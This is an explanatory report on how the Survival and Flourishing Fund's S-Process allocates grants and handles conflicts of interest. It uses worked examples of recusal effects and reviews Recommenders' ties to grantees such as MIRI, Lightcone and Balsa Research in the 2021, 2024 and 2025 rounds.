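# Conflicts of interest and recommender independence at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

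## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants, and where conflicts of interest arise

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic programme that organises grants to charities, university groups and some companies working on humanity's long-term future. Most grantees work on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, and the rest on biosecurity and other subjects. Longterm Wiki's page *Survival and Flourishing Fund* calls SFF a "virtual fund", meaning that it coordinates other people's giving. It has no endowment to spend.

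Most of SFF's giving comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. SFF uses the term "Funder" for a donor whose money it allocates in a grant round, and Tallinn has been the only Funder in the recent main rounds. SFF's first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The main round came to $19.86 million in 2024 and $34.92 million in 2025, though grantees receive nearly $10 million of the 2025 figure only if they raise matching money elsewhere. By early 2026, SFF counted about $152 million in giving across all its programmes.

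For each round, SFF's staff invite a small panel of evaluators, called Recommenders, to score the applications rather than scoring them themselves. Many Recommenders work in the field they are helping to fund, which creates conflicts of interest, meaning personal, professional or financial ties that could sway their judgement of an applicant. Such a tie is a conflict whether or not it sways anyone. Outsiders usually can't tell if it did, and the Recommender may not know either.

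### The S-Process, step by step

SFF chooses grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and has published an outline of it. Much of the finer detail below comes from people who took part in earlier rounds, several of them around 2021, and the software may have changed since.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund begins a round by inviting Recommenders from a list of candidates that it draws up with the Funder, according to its guidance for 2026. One Recommender from 2021 described a larger role for Tallinn, saying that he chose the candidates, looked for a range of views and a mix of new and returning members, and left the final selection partly to chance. The panel changes from round to round, but some members return. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists six Recommenders by name and leaves another six anonymous. Three of the named Recommenders served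 again in 2025.

SFF then requires the Recommenders to skim every application that has secured a place in the round, usually by winning a small early grant, but they do not have to evaluate each one fully. At this stage they also declare their conflicts of interest, and the panel votes on whether any of them must step aside from a particular applicant (recusal).

Next, each Recommender puts numbers on the applicants. Participants describe three settings for each one:

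- the value of the first dollar the applicant receives;
- the amount beyond which a further dollar would be useless;
- the shape of the curve between those two points.

The curve, which SFF calls a marginal value function, can only stay level or fall, so more money never makes the next dollar more useful. In the simplest case it is a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *a* and money becomes useless at *b* dollars, then after the applicant has received *x* dollars, the next dollar is worth *a*(1 − *x*/*b*). Halfway to *b*, the next dollar is worth half as much as the first.

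These values have no common unit. If a Recommender multiplied every score by ten, the result would not change, because the software only compares that person's scores with each other.

After the first scoring, the panel meets, usually several times. Recommenders read each other's notes, vote on which applicants to discuss, debate them, and revise their curves. The software flags the applicants they disagree on most. Recommenders can see roughly which grants their current numbers would produce, and can keep changing those numbers until the last meeting ends.

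Tallinn, as the Funder, evaluates the Recommenders in the same way that they evaluate applicants. For each Recommender, he draws a curve that sets how much he values the first dollar they direct and how quickly that value falls with each additional dollar. A Recommender whose reasoning impresses him directs more money. One participant reported that the most heavily weighted Recommender in a 2021 round directed about twice as much as the least heavily weighted.

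Then the software runs the simulation, $1,000 at a time. It passes the first $1,000 to the simulated Recommender whom the Funder currently values most, and that simulated Recommender gives it to the applicant they rank highest. The Funder's value for that Recommender and the Recommender's value for that applicant both drop a little. The software repeats this until the budget runs out. If the Funder rates all the Recommenders equally, they take turns, which is how the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the algorithm. If the Funder trusts one of them more, that person gets more turns.

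An applicant's curve falls with every dollar it receives, whoever the money comes from. If other Recommenders have already funded a Recommender's favourite applicant, that Recommender's turns go to the next applicant down. The grants listed under a Recommender's name can therefore look odd, because they show what was left to fund when those turns came, which may not be what the Recommender liked best.

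The process's recommendations are advisory. The Funder can make final adjustments, and SFF expressly leaves him free to make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company that helps run the rounds, can also decline to facilitate a grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026).

### Why one supporter is enough

Suppose six Recommenders are considering two applicants. One Recommender thinks the first is the best use of money in the round, and the other five would give it nothing. All six think the second is decent, but each can name many better applicants.

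In a majority vote, the first applicant loses five to one, and the second might well pass. The S-Process favors the first applicant instead. The enthusiast spends their first turn on that applicant, and the five zeros don't reduce the amount. They only mean that those five recommenders won't spend their own turns there. The second applicant gets nothing until a recommender has funded everything they like better, and the money may run out before then.

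The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) states that the system is designed to generally favour things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited to fund. It adds that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. In that round, at least two Recommenders publicly objected to a grant for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but SFF still recommended $667,000 for it. Since 2024, SFF has also included a simulated Recommender that averages everyone's values. This gives the group's average opinion some influence, but the simulated Recommender accounted for only about a tenth of the money recommended in 2025.

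There is a decent case for the design. Committees tend to settle on whatever nobody minds, and a funder looking for unusual projects has reason to avoid that. The rule also protects applicants from hostile panel members. A Recommender whose own organisation competes with an applicant cannot vote it down, and can only try to talk the others out of it. (That does happen. The 2021 participant recalled several organisations that went unfunded after colleagues called them harmful.)

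The standard worry about such systems is the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, and that person is often the one who has made a mistake. The 2021 participant complained that the process hardly distinguished between a Recommender finding an applicant unimpressive and finding it harmful.

A conflict of interest can make a Recommender more optimistic about a charity than anyone else on the panel. In the S-Process, a Recommender who wants to help a friend's charity can do so without persuading anyone, whereas majority voting on a panel of six would require the support of three colleagues. In 2025 the twelve human Recommenders directed nearly $31 million, an average of about $2.6 million each. The largest total for any single applicant was $2.04 million, so an average Recommender's share could have paid for any grant that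 year.

Favouritism also doesn't have to look extreme. Suppose that when a Recommender's turns run out, their best remaining option is worth *t* per dollar. Suppose also that an applicant funded only by this Recommender has a straight-line curve, where the first dollar is worth *a* and the applicant could usefully spend *b* dollars. The applicant will have received *b*(1 − *t*/*a*) dollars. Raising *a* increases the grant by less and less, whereas raising *b* increases it in proportion as long as *t* stays about the same. A biased Recommender can therefore give a friend's charity an ordinary ranking but a generous estimate of how much money it could use. Colleagues would have trouble spotting this, and the Recommender might too.

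The main check on favouritism within the mechanism itself is that Tallinn, as the Funder, moves last. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, explained in Austin Chen's *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects* that this lets the Funder look at how well each Recommender has reasoned before deciding how much money to send through them. Habryka was concerned with a different abuse, in which a Recommender marks down an organisation they like because they expect someone else to fund it, and saves their own turns for other things. But a Funder who reads the Recommenders' notes could catch favouritism in the same way, if it shows in the notes.

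### Three kinds of tie

The clearest conflict of interest arises when a Recommender works for an applicant. If a Recommender runs a research institute that has asked for $500,000, the grant would pay their colleagues and perhaps part of the Recommender's own salary. Almost everyone would agree that this person shouldn't decide on the application. Such ties are easy to find because staff lists are usually public.

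Friendship and past collaboration are harder to deal with. Suppose a Recommender wrote two papers with an applicant's founder some years ago, and they still have dinner every month. No money passes between them. The Recommender may honestly believe the founder is brilliant, and may be right, having worked with them closely. But someone without that history might have scored the same application lower. There is also no obvious place to draw the line, because many relationships fall between sharing a house, which probably counts as a conflict, and chatting at a conference, which probably doesn't.

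A third kind of tie is between a Recommender and the donor. Suppose a Recommender works for a charity that hasn't applied in this round but gets a third of its budget from Tallinn. The Recommender has no stake in any one application, but has a reason to please Tallinn when scoring all of them. They might favour projects Tallinn is known to like, or go easy on an organisation he has backed for years. Their charity may also be competing with the applicants for his money next year. Recusal does little about this kind of tie, because Recommenders recuse themselves from one applicant at a time and the tie affects every applicant.

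These ties often overlap. The founder of one funded group may be an old colleague of another group's founder, and the same donor may support both groups.

### Independent of whom?

A February 2026 copy of SFF's home page, kept by Longterm Wiki, describes the Recommenders as "independent assessors". "Independent" could mean three different things here, and a Recommender can be independent in one sense but not another.

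Most people who talk about conflicts of interest mean recommenders' ties to applicants. Declarations and recusals are meant to protect recommenders' independence from applicants.

By design, Recommenders in the S-Process don't evaluate applications independently of one another. They read each other's notes and revise their numbers after discussion, and SFF puts no limits on what they say to each other outside the meetings. This is useful because one member may know something that decides whether an application succeeds. It also means that a Recommender with an undeclared tie to an applicant can influence other Recommenders' funding recommendations as well as their own.

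Recommenders also depend on the Funder. Tallinn helps decide who sits on the panel, sets how much money each member directs, and can change the result. His published priorities guide the Recommenders without binding them, and SFF points out that Recommenders sometimes support work outside those priorities. Still, the 2021 participant thought that a Recommender who strayed far enough could expect a much smaller share of the money and no invitation to return. This is reasonable from Tallinn's point of view, since it is his money and he needs to be able to stop relying on a bad adviser. But he is an awkward safeguard against bias, because the power that lets him discipline a biased Recommender also gives every Recommender a reason to please him.

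### Knowing the applicants and being tied to them

The simplest remedy, appointing only recommenders with no ties to any applicant, would exclude most of the people who can tell a good application from a bad one, because the field is so small. People who know whether a research group does careful work have generally worked with it, hired from it or argued with it for years.

Time pressure makes this knowledge more valuable. Chen remarked to Habryka that a Recommender has to read hundreds of applications, and SFF asks Recommenders only to skim most of them. The 2021 participant said that Recommenders fell back on impressions they already had, and that an applicant started well behind if nobody on the panel knew its people or trusted someone who did. So personal connections affect the results even when no Recommender has anything to gain.

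Full-time grantmakers with no other job in the field would have fewer employment ties. Habryka doubts that they would choose better, because he thinks people who only give out money lose touch with the work they are judging. He was planning a competing version of the S-Process when he said this, so he had a stake in the question. The experience of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a larger funder in the same field, suggests that professional staff have conflicts too. Its conflict-of-interest policy acknowledges that its team's connections provide useful context but also create "actual, potential, or perceived conflicts of interest".

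SFF has chosen to seat people who have ties and to deal with those ties one applicant at a time.

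## The conflict-of-interest rule and the 2021 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published very little about conflicts of interest, and its public documents don't appear to include a stand-alone policy on them. Its FAQ, last updated in March 2026, covers eligibility, deadlines and payment but has no entry on conflicts of interest. *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), the main application form for the second 2021 round, required an organisation chart and a list of anonymised salaries but had no question about ties to Recommenders. Many non-profits publish their conflict-of-interest policies, including the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations.

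SFF may well give its Recommenders private instructions. A participant in an earlier round recalled "disclosure and conflict of interest policies" but didn't describe them.

SFF describes one narrow kind of recusal, which applies to Speculation Grants. These are quick grants that SFF makes before a round, on the advice of about 40 people called Speculators, who each have a budget for them. In the following round, the S-Process values each grant, and SFF raises or lowers the Speculator's budget to match. A Speculator who also sits on the panel could therefore score their own grant highly and get more money to give away. To prevent this, the software removes that person's values while it evaluates the grant, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a page last updated in February 2025.

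In a worked example on the same page, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and spends $50,000 on a grant. The panel's values make that grant worth $33,000 on SFF's scale, and Tallinn has set aside enough money to triple every such value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and ends up with $249,000. If Alice could raise the score, each extra dollar of assessed value would bring up to three dollars of new budget, so it makes sense to keep Alice out of the scoring. But this recusal only covers the scoring of a past grant. SFF doesn't say there whether Alice, as a Recommender, may direct new money to the same organisation in the main simulation.

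### The rule as one Recommender described it

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is the 2021 participant mentioned earlier, gives the fullest account of the general rule. He sat on the panel for the second 2021 round. His account is one member's description of that round, and SFF may have changed the rule since.

The panel voted on every declared conflict at its first meeting, and on any new ones that came up later. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion, and could not give the applicant any money.

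Mowshowitz doesn't define a conflict of interest or say how many votes it took to establish one. The rule also relies on people to disclose their own conflicts. In a field this small, colleagues will know about many undeclared ties, but he doesn't say whether they could report them.

Mowshowitz's own two recusals suggest what the panel counted as a conflict. He recused himself from Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind the online forum LessWrong, which wanted to provide offices and practical support for people doing useful work, mainly on AI safety. He wrote on LessWrong often, knew the team well, counted one of them as a close friend, and belonged, at least loosely, to the group Lightcone planned to help. He gave no sign of working there, so the panel seems to have treated friendship and a shared interest as enough for a recusal. Early in his account he wasn't sure this recusal had been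 necessary, but by the end he had decided it was right. He called his other recusal, from the Median Foundation, completely necessary but didn't say what the tie was.

Mowshowitz thought he would have funded Lightcone even as a complete outsider, but he added that nobody could be confident of that, which is a good reason to let colleagues decide.

The permission to answer questions may matter more than it seems. Mowshowitz was sceptical about a grant to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which passes money on to smaller projects, and he asked about it in a meeting. The discussion cleared things up for a colleague, who then funded it far more generously than Mowshowitz thought wise. Answers from a friend of an applicant can influence a colleague in the same way.

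### What recusal does to the money

Mowshowitz believed that his recusal cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. He also thought that recusal matters less than people would expect, because other Recommenders often compensate for it. An invented example shows how both can be true.

Suppose two Recommenders, A and B, each have $100,000 to allocate and take turns. There are three applicants, X, Y and Z. The value a Recommender places on each additional dollar to an applicant falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. A values the first dollar to X at 10 and to Y at 8, and places no value on funding Z. B values the first dollar to X at 4 and to Z at 6, and places no value on funding Y.

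With no recusal, A gives the first $40,000 to X, which lowers the value A places on another dollar to X from 10 to 8, the same as for Y. A then splits the rest between X and Y. B gives everything to Z. Even after B has spent it all, B values another dollar to Z at 3 and another dollar to X at only about 2.7, because A has already given X so much.

Suppose the panel recuses A from X. All of A's money goes to Y. B funds Z until the next dollar there is worth 4, which takes about $67,000, and then divides the remaining $33,000 between X and Z.

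| | X receives | Y receives | Z receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recusal | $67,000 | $33,000 | $100,000 |
| A recused from X | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

X loses about $47,000. B replaces $20,000 of what A would have given X by giving $20,000 less to Z, an applicant with no connection to A. A still directs $100,000.

How much funding X loses depends on how much B values it. If B thought X was worthless, X's funding would fall from $67,000 to nothing. If B valued X and Z equally, with the first dollar to each valued at 6, X's funding would fall only from about $77,000 to $50,000. So an applicant loses the most from recusal when the conflicted Recommender is its only supporter.

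A recommender could also get around the rule. Suppose A, who is recused from X, gives Z a very high score and allocates the whole $100,000 to it. B then sees that Z has plenty of money and switches to X, which ends up with about $67,000, the same as if A had not been recused. A would have to give up funding Y to do this, and a Funder reading A's notes might wonder why. Mowshowitz wrote that the 2021 round offered many strategic options, but he emphasized that his colleagues were trying to cooperate, and there is no sign that any of them tried this one.

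SFF still recommended $880,000 for Lightcone in that round. Tallinn provided $380,000 and the Casey and Family Foundation, another Funder at the time, provided $500,000 (the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021)). Nobody has published an estimate of what Lightcone would have received if Mowshowitz had taken part.

### The advantage of being known

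Recusal applies only to ties that the panel considers serious enough. Mowshowitz thought weaker ties were clearly an advantage, and his list of things that help an applicant get funded includes "Associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest."

People who know insiders gain part of their advantage before scoring starts, because they hear about SFF and learn how to write an application that will do well. The rest comes during the round, when Recommenders fall back on what they already know. Mowshowitz also noticed that groups openly connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, tended to get the benefit of the doubt. By his count, most of the round's $9.6 million went to organisations with that branding. He is a critic of the movement, so his reading of other people's motives deserves some caution.

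Mowshowitz's most detailed example is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for ways to feed people after a nuclear war. Some Recommenders worried about its honesty because it had averaged several estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war without lowering the result to reflect the decades in which no war had happened, and hadn't changed the figure when someone pointed this out. Mowshowitz agreed that the figure was wrong, but he suspected that the panel was holding an outsider to a standard that better-connected groups would also have failed. ALLFED disputed that it had made a mistake, though it revised its estimate after talking to Mowshowitz. The panel broadly agreed to fund it anyway, and it received $979,000, probably less than it would have without the dispute.

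None of this would lead to a recusal. If anything, the rule gives applicants a reason to get as close to the panel as they can without causing one. Mowshowitz suggested hiring people to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders start, so that the panel would depend less on impressions it already had.

Recommenders can also invite applicants. Mowshowitz invited Emergent Ventures India, a programme that backs promising individuals, because he admired how its founder, the economist Tyler Cowen, picked people. It received $115,000. Recommenders can still add applications to a round directly, although this is rare, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Mowshowitz presented his invitation as a way to reach people outside the usual circle, and it probably was, but a Recommender with a narrower range of contacts could use the same freedom to invite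 friends.

### The veto on publication

In the first 2021 round, any Recommender could veto the panel's official endorsement of a grant. The Funder could still make a vetoed grant, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would leave it off the round's published list, according to its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). SFF said that any grants it made itself would still appear on its home page eventually, without the S-Process label.

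This made it harder to check for favouritism, because the most disputed grants were the most likely to be missing from the list, and outsiders couldn't tell how many were missing.

The second panel started with the same veto rule but unanimously agreed to drop it. Mowshowitz explained that he would have felt obliged to veto one grant, and possibly two more if they had gone ahead, because people would take his failure to object as approval. Other Recommenders had noticed the same problem. Without the veto, SFF could publish the disputed grants, and a grant's appearance on the list no longer implied that every Recommender had accepted it.

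The list for the second round therefore includes $485,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, the one funded organisation that Mowshowitz considered actively harmful. With the veto in place, he would have kept it off. Even so, SFF described both 2021 lists as covering "most" of the endorsed recommendations, so neither is certain to be complete. (SFF later introduced disendorsement, which lets Recommenders object in public while the grant stays on the list.)

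### Oliver Habryka's two roles

Oliver Habryka was a Recommender in both 2021 rounds and also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants, many to individuals. SFF recommended $675,000 from Tallinn for that fund in the first round and another $1,417,000 in the second, the largest grant on the list. Habryka also led the team behind LessWrong and Lightcone. LessWrong's grant in the first round was $1,055,000, and Lightcone's in the second was $880,000.

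Under the rule that Mowshowitz described, the panel would presumably have recused Habryka from all of these. Neither announcement records any recusals, and outsiders know about Mowshowitz's two only because he chose to write about them. The lack of a recorded recusal for Habryka is therefore not evidence that he took part in these decisions.

The grant amounts also don't show whether Habryka directed money to the Long-Term Future Fund, because the 2021 lists name the Funder who paid for each grant but not the Recommender who directed it. Each panel had six members, and any of the other five could have directed the money. Mowshowitz's account covers only the second round, so it is unclear whether the first panel followed the same rule.

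A manager of a grantmaking fund has an unusual kind of stake in it. Habryka could have had such a stake without personally gaining any money. If a Recommender sends money to a fund they help run, they then help decide where that money goes next, without the rest of the SFF panel.

SFF lets Recommenders publish their own scores, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of colleagues who asked to stay anonymous. Habryka could therefore publish his scores for these four grants, which would probably show whether he had stepped aside.

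### Strict and lenient recusal

Habryka had already worked on this problem for the Long-Term Future Fund. In February 2020, he published a first draft of a conflict-of-interest policy for the fund in *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020), stressing that he wasn't very attached to anything in it. The draft was meant to supplement a narrower policy from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund.

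Habryka wanted to be very open about ties and to use recusals sparingly. He worried that if managers with ties withdrew, their colleagues would have to either take their word that a grant was good or pass up some of the best opportunities. An anonymous commenter replied that it was the fund's job to solve this problem. The commenter agreed that applicants shouldn't lose grants because of their personal lives, but also wanted a suitably strict policy. They asked what would happen if several managers had to recuse themselves from the same decision.

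Habryka thought there were strong arguments for Open Philanthropy's reluctance to recuse people, but he wanted the fund to disclose more than Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy's published summary defines conflicts broadly and applies to hiring and the choice of suppliers as well as to grants. A funder can define conflicts broadly and still recuse people rarely, because declaring a tie and stepping aside are separate steps.

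The lenient approach suited the Long-Term Future Fund better than it would suit SFF. Before the draft, managers there noted possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, including conflicts they suspected in each other, and the other managers decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could also veto any grant, so the others could block one if a manager was too generous to a friend.

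Recommenders in the S-Process have no such power over each other's grants. With lenient recusal, the Funder's own judgement would be almost the only check on a Recommender biased towards a friend's charity. Strict recusal also hurts an applicant's chances less at SFF than it would on a committee that votes, because the applicant needs only one other supporter. The case for strict recusal looks strong when an application involves a Recommender's employer or close friends.

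Sometimes only one person on the panel understands an unusual project, often because they have worked with the people behind it. If the panel recuses that person, the project may get no funding, even if it is good.

One way to soften this is to match the response to the size of the tie. The *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (2025), which the moderators of a discussion site for effective altruism adopted that July, does this. Moderators mention even small ties, and the bigger the tie, the stronger the case for a colleague to take the lead. Someone with a modest connection can still contribute, while someone whose partner or employer is involved should avoid even appearing to press for a result. SFF could similarly cap how much a Recommender with a mild tie can direct to an applicant. In the round Mowshowitz described, a Recommender could either fund an applicant without limit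 or not at all.

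## The 2024 and 2025 rounds: grants to organisations with ties to Recommenders

The 2021 lists named only the Funder behind each grant. Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also published which part of the panel directed the money. It still doesn't publish individual scores or a list of recusals, but outsiders can now roughly compare a Recommender's known ties with the part of the panel that directed a grant.

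### Three tracks and an average

In 2024, SFF split its twelve Recommenders into a Main Track of six and two tracks of three, Freedom and Fairness. Each track has its own emphasis, but its members can fund any applicant in the round. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track in both 2024 and 2025. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he explained that his instructions that year were to put more weight on freedom, especially where it bears on AI. He still looked at every application and funded the ones he thought best.

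The Synthetic Mean Recommender averages the values of all twelve Recommenders, weighted equally, and takes turns in the simulation as a human Recommender does.

For every grant, SFF lists the amount that came from each track and from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The totals, with averages worked out from them, were:

| | People | 2024 total | 2024 per person | 2025 total | 2025 per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
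| Main Track | 6 | $11.78m | $1.96m | $14.97m | $2.50m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29m | $1.10m | $13.99m | $4.66m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26m | $0.75m | $1.80m | $0.60m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $1.69m | – | $3.58m | – |

A zero is the most useful entry in SFF's list because if a track gave an applicant nothing, none of its members directed money to that applicant, except through their small share of the average. Any other amount could have come from one member or from all of them.

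The amounts are also a poor guide to how much anyone liked an applicant. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) regretted that quirks in how that year's matching funds worked, and his own attempts to adjust for them, had led him to give too little to the Effective Institutions Project.

### MIRI in 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that campaigns for an international agreement to halt the race towards superintelligent AI. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI named Bourgon as its chief executive and Soares as its president. Mowshowitz had listed Bourgon as one of MIRI's leaders a year earlier.

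SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest total in the round. The Freedom Track directed $1,561,000 of it, more than it gave any other applicant. The Main Track directed $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender gave MIRI nothing.

This is roughly what one would expect if the panel had recused Bourgon and Soares, leaving the other four Main Track members to decide whether MIRI got anything from their track. It would be surprising if the two had scored their own employer freely and generously, because an average Main Track member directed $2.5 million, so either could have funded the whole grant.

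But the split can't prove a recusal. In 2024, MIRI's entire grant of $54,000 came from the Freedom Track. Neither Bourgon nor Soares was among the named Recommenders that year, although half the panel was anonymous. Perhaps most Main Track members preferred other applicants in both years. Bourgon and Soares might also have held back without formally recusing themselves, or seen that the Freedom Track was going to fund MIRI anyway. The split also doesn't show what either of them said about MIRI to colleagues.

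SFF later simulated how the same scores would have allocated a bigger budget. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that an extra $5 million would have brought MIRI only $30,000 more, and an extra $15 million would have brought it $160,000 more. MIRI can't have been near the top of many Recommenders' lists for the additional money. This could be because the panel had little enthusiasm for MIRI outside the Freedom Track, or because MIRI's two likeliest supporters were not part of the scoring.

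SFF lists $1,392,000 of the grant as a matching pledge, which pays out only as the grantee raises money elsewhere, and the other $215,000 as an earlier Speculation Grant. MIRI (2025) told donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million they gave, dollar for dollar. The fundraiser brought in $1,802,437 before matching and $3,409,437 with it, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The difference of $1,607,000 equals the whole grant, so the Speculation Grant seems to have been part of the match too.

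Matching gives a small outside check on the panel, because about 350 other donors also had to think MIRI was worth supporting. It also makes the split harder to interpret. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave applicants a boost in the simulation if they accepted matching pledges, so some of MIRI's total may reflect its acceptance of matching rather than how highly anyone rated it.

### What happens to a recused person's scores

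SFF doesn't explain how it treats recusals when it calculates the average. There are at least three ways to do it, and they can lead to quite different grants.

Suppose the panel recuses two of its twelve members from an applicant. The other ten all value the first dollar given to the applicant at 6, and the two recused members would have valued it at 10. Everyone's value per dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. Nobody else funds the applicant, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender's turns run out when its best remaining option is worth 5.5 per dollar.

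| Treatment of the two recused members | Average value of the first dollar | Grant from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6.0 | $83,000 |
| Count them as zero | 5.0 | nothing |
| Keep their own scores | 6.7 | $175,000 |

Leaving recused members out of the scoring is the fairest option. Counting their scores as zero would penalise the applicant for knowing people on the panel, and keeping their scores would let them help their friends despite the recusal. SFF's software can already leave a person out, as it does when a Recommender's own Speculation Grant is scored.

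The sums at stake are fairly small. One person's equal share of the Synthetic Mean Recommender's $3.58 million in 2025 was about $300,000, spread over all the applicants. Keeping the two leaders' scores evidently didn't bring MIRI any money, but counting those scores as zero could help explain why MIRI received nothing from the average.

### When a tied organisation hosts the project

Many small projects have no charity of their own, so they receive grants through a host organisation. In 2025, SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, led by the mathematical AI researcher Sam Eisenstat, with half to go through MIRI. The Main Track accounted for $251,000 of the total, the Freedom Track for $195,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender for $147,000.

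The track that included MIRI's two leaders gave more than five times as much to this project as to MIRI. SFF doesn't say whether the panel, if it recused them from the decision on MIRI, also recused them from the one on Eisenstat.

MIRI's connection to the project looks closer than that of hosts that do little more than pass money on to dozens of unrelated projects, where a tie to the host would hardly matter. Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, described the project as two people doing research at MIRI. If Bourgon and Soares were in effect scoring the work of people at their own institute, that should count as a conflict, even if none of the money paid for MIRI's own campaigns. However, MIRI had already closed the team that did this kind of theoretical research, so its leaders may have had little stake in continuing it.

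The project also had support beyond MIRI's leaders. In 2024 it received $103,000, all from the Freedom Track. In 2025 the Freedom Track nearly doubled its contribution, and the average of the whole panel was also high enough to produce a grant. The Main Track gave the project nothing in 2024 and $251,000 in 2025, the year MIRI's leaders were listed on it by name, but the track's membership and budget had also changed in other ways.

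The question of whether a tie to a host counts as a conflict also comes up with Lightcone, where it affects a lot of money. Mowshowitz again declared a conflict in both years, this time also citing his seat on the board of a related charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. In 2025 his track gave Lightcone $26,000, but it gave $429,000 to four projects that receive their money through Lightcone. His two colleagues could have directed all of that.

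Lightcone also provides the best public sign that recusals still applied in 2025. Mowshowitz called it his "top pick across all categories" for donors that year. If he had been free to fund it, his early turns should have gone there, and an average Freedom Track member had over $4.6 million to direct. The $26,000 is much easier to explain if he had stepped aside. (His list was advice for donors outside SFF, though, so it may not match the scores he would have entered.)

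### Grants to Freedom Track members' own projects

Mowshowitz founded and leads Balsa Research, a small think tank that wants the Jones Act repealed. The act is an American law restricting which ships can carry goods between US ports. In 2024 SFF recommended $33,000 for Balsa under its legal name, Balsa Policy Institute. The full amount came from the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was a Recommender alongside Nell Watson, a researcher in AI ethics, and one anonymous colleague.

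Under the 2021 rule, he could not have directed money to Balsa, so the $33,000 would have come from Watson, the anonymous member, or both. But neither of his *Big Nonprofits* posts mentions a recusal from Balsa, and SFF doesn't record one. There is no evidence that he funded his own organisation, but no public document rules it out.

The grant to Balsa was small, about 3% of the roughly $1 million that Mowshowitz thought depended on his decisions that year. He wrote that he didn't intend to take pay from Balsa unless donors gave money for that purpose. He would still have had a stake in the grant, since Balsa was his project. Balsa does not appear in SFF's 2025 list.

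Watson was in a similar position. In 2024 the Freedom Track directed $38,000 to Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on AI and psychological manipulation at the European Responsible Artificial Intelligence Office. Mowshowitz listed Watson as its leader, misspelling the first name, and said he was "excited to help this get funded", so the grant had at least one supporter on the track besides Watson. No colleague has publicly expressed similar support for funding Balsa.

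In 2025 SFF recommended $80,000 for Creed.Space, a project that lets people choose which ethical rules an AI system should follow. Watson's team created the project, according to Singularity University's *A New Moral Compass for AI*. The Freedom Track directed $79,000 and the Fairness Track $1,000. Nobody has said publicly whether Watson was recused from the decision.

Even a proper recusal does not fully remove a conflict of interest in a group this small. Mowshowitz wrote that the 2024 arrangement cut the Freedom Track's three members off from the rest of the panel, so he could compare notes with only two people. Each track met three or four times, for three hours each time. If one member steps aside, the other two have to judge the project of someone they are working with closely, and may find it awkward to give it nothing. This was less of a problem for MIRI, because nearly all its money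 came from people on a different track from its leaders.

### Anonymity and public objections

Six of the twelve Recommenders chose to remain anonymous in 2024, and three did in 2025. Outsiders can't check an anonymous Recommender's ties, or even tell whether a grantee's director was on the panel. SFF's staff, the Funder and at least some colleagues presumably know who they are.

There are good reasons to let Recommenders stay anonymous. A Recommender may have to turn down friends, former colleagues or a possible future employer, and would probably be more honest if those people never found out. Anonymity also makes it harder for fundraisers to target Recommenders. Mowshowitz wrote that Tallinn created SFF largely so that other people would make his donation decisions, and he wouldn't have to worry that people he talked to were trying to raise money from him.

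Mowshowitz could settle the question about Balsa by publishing his scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets Recommenders share both their first and final versions, and publishing both would also show whether a score changed after the panel's discussions. But if both named members of the Freedom Track published everything, readers could work out by subtraction much of what their anonymous colleague had done. SFF accepts that sharing may make this easier, but it discourages deliberate attempts to identify colleagues.

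Publishing scores also doesn't reveal every tie. Mowshowitz has been unusually open about his conflicts, but anonymous donors pay for his writing. He says they never try to influence it, but readers can't verify this.

SFF could publish the number of recusals in each round without naming anyone. This would at least confirm that the rule was in use, and it probably wouldn't make Recommenders less candid. Listing the applicants involved would be more useful but riskier, because a recusal involving a small charity might identify an anonymous Recommender who works there.

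SFF marks each disendorsement, or public objection by a Recommender, with an asterisk, but doesn't publish the objectors' names or reasons. Only three grants in the two rounds carry the mark:

| Grant | Year | Amount | Source | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter Cities Institute | 2024 | $119,000 | Freedom Track | two |
| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $667,000 | Main Track and Synthetic Mean Recommender | at least two |
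| Zig Zag Technology | 2025 | $30,000 | Freedom Track | one |

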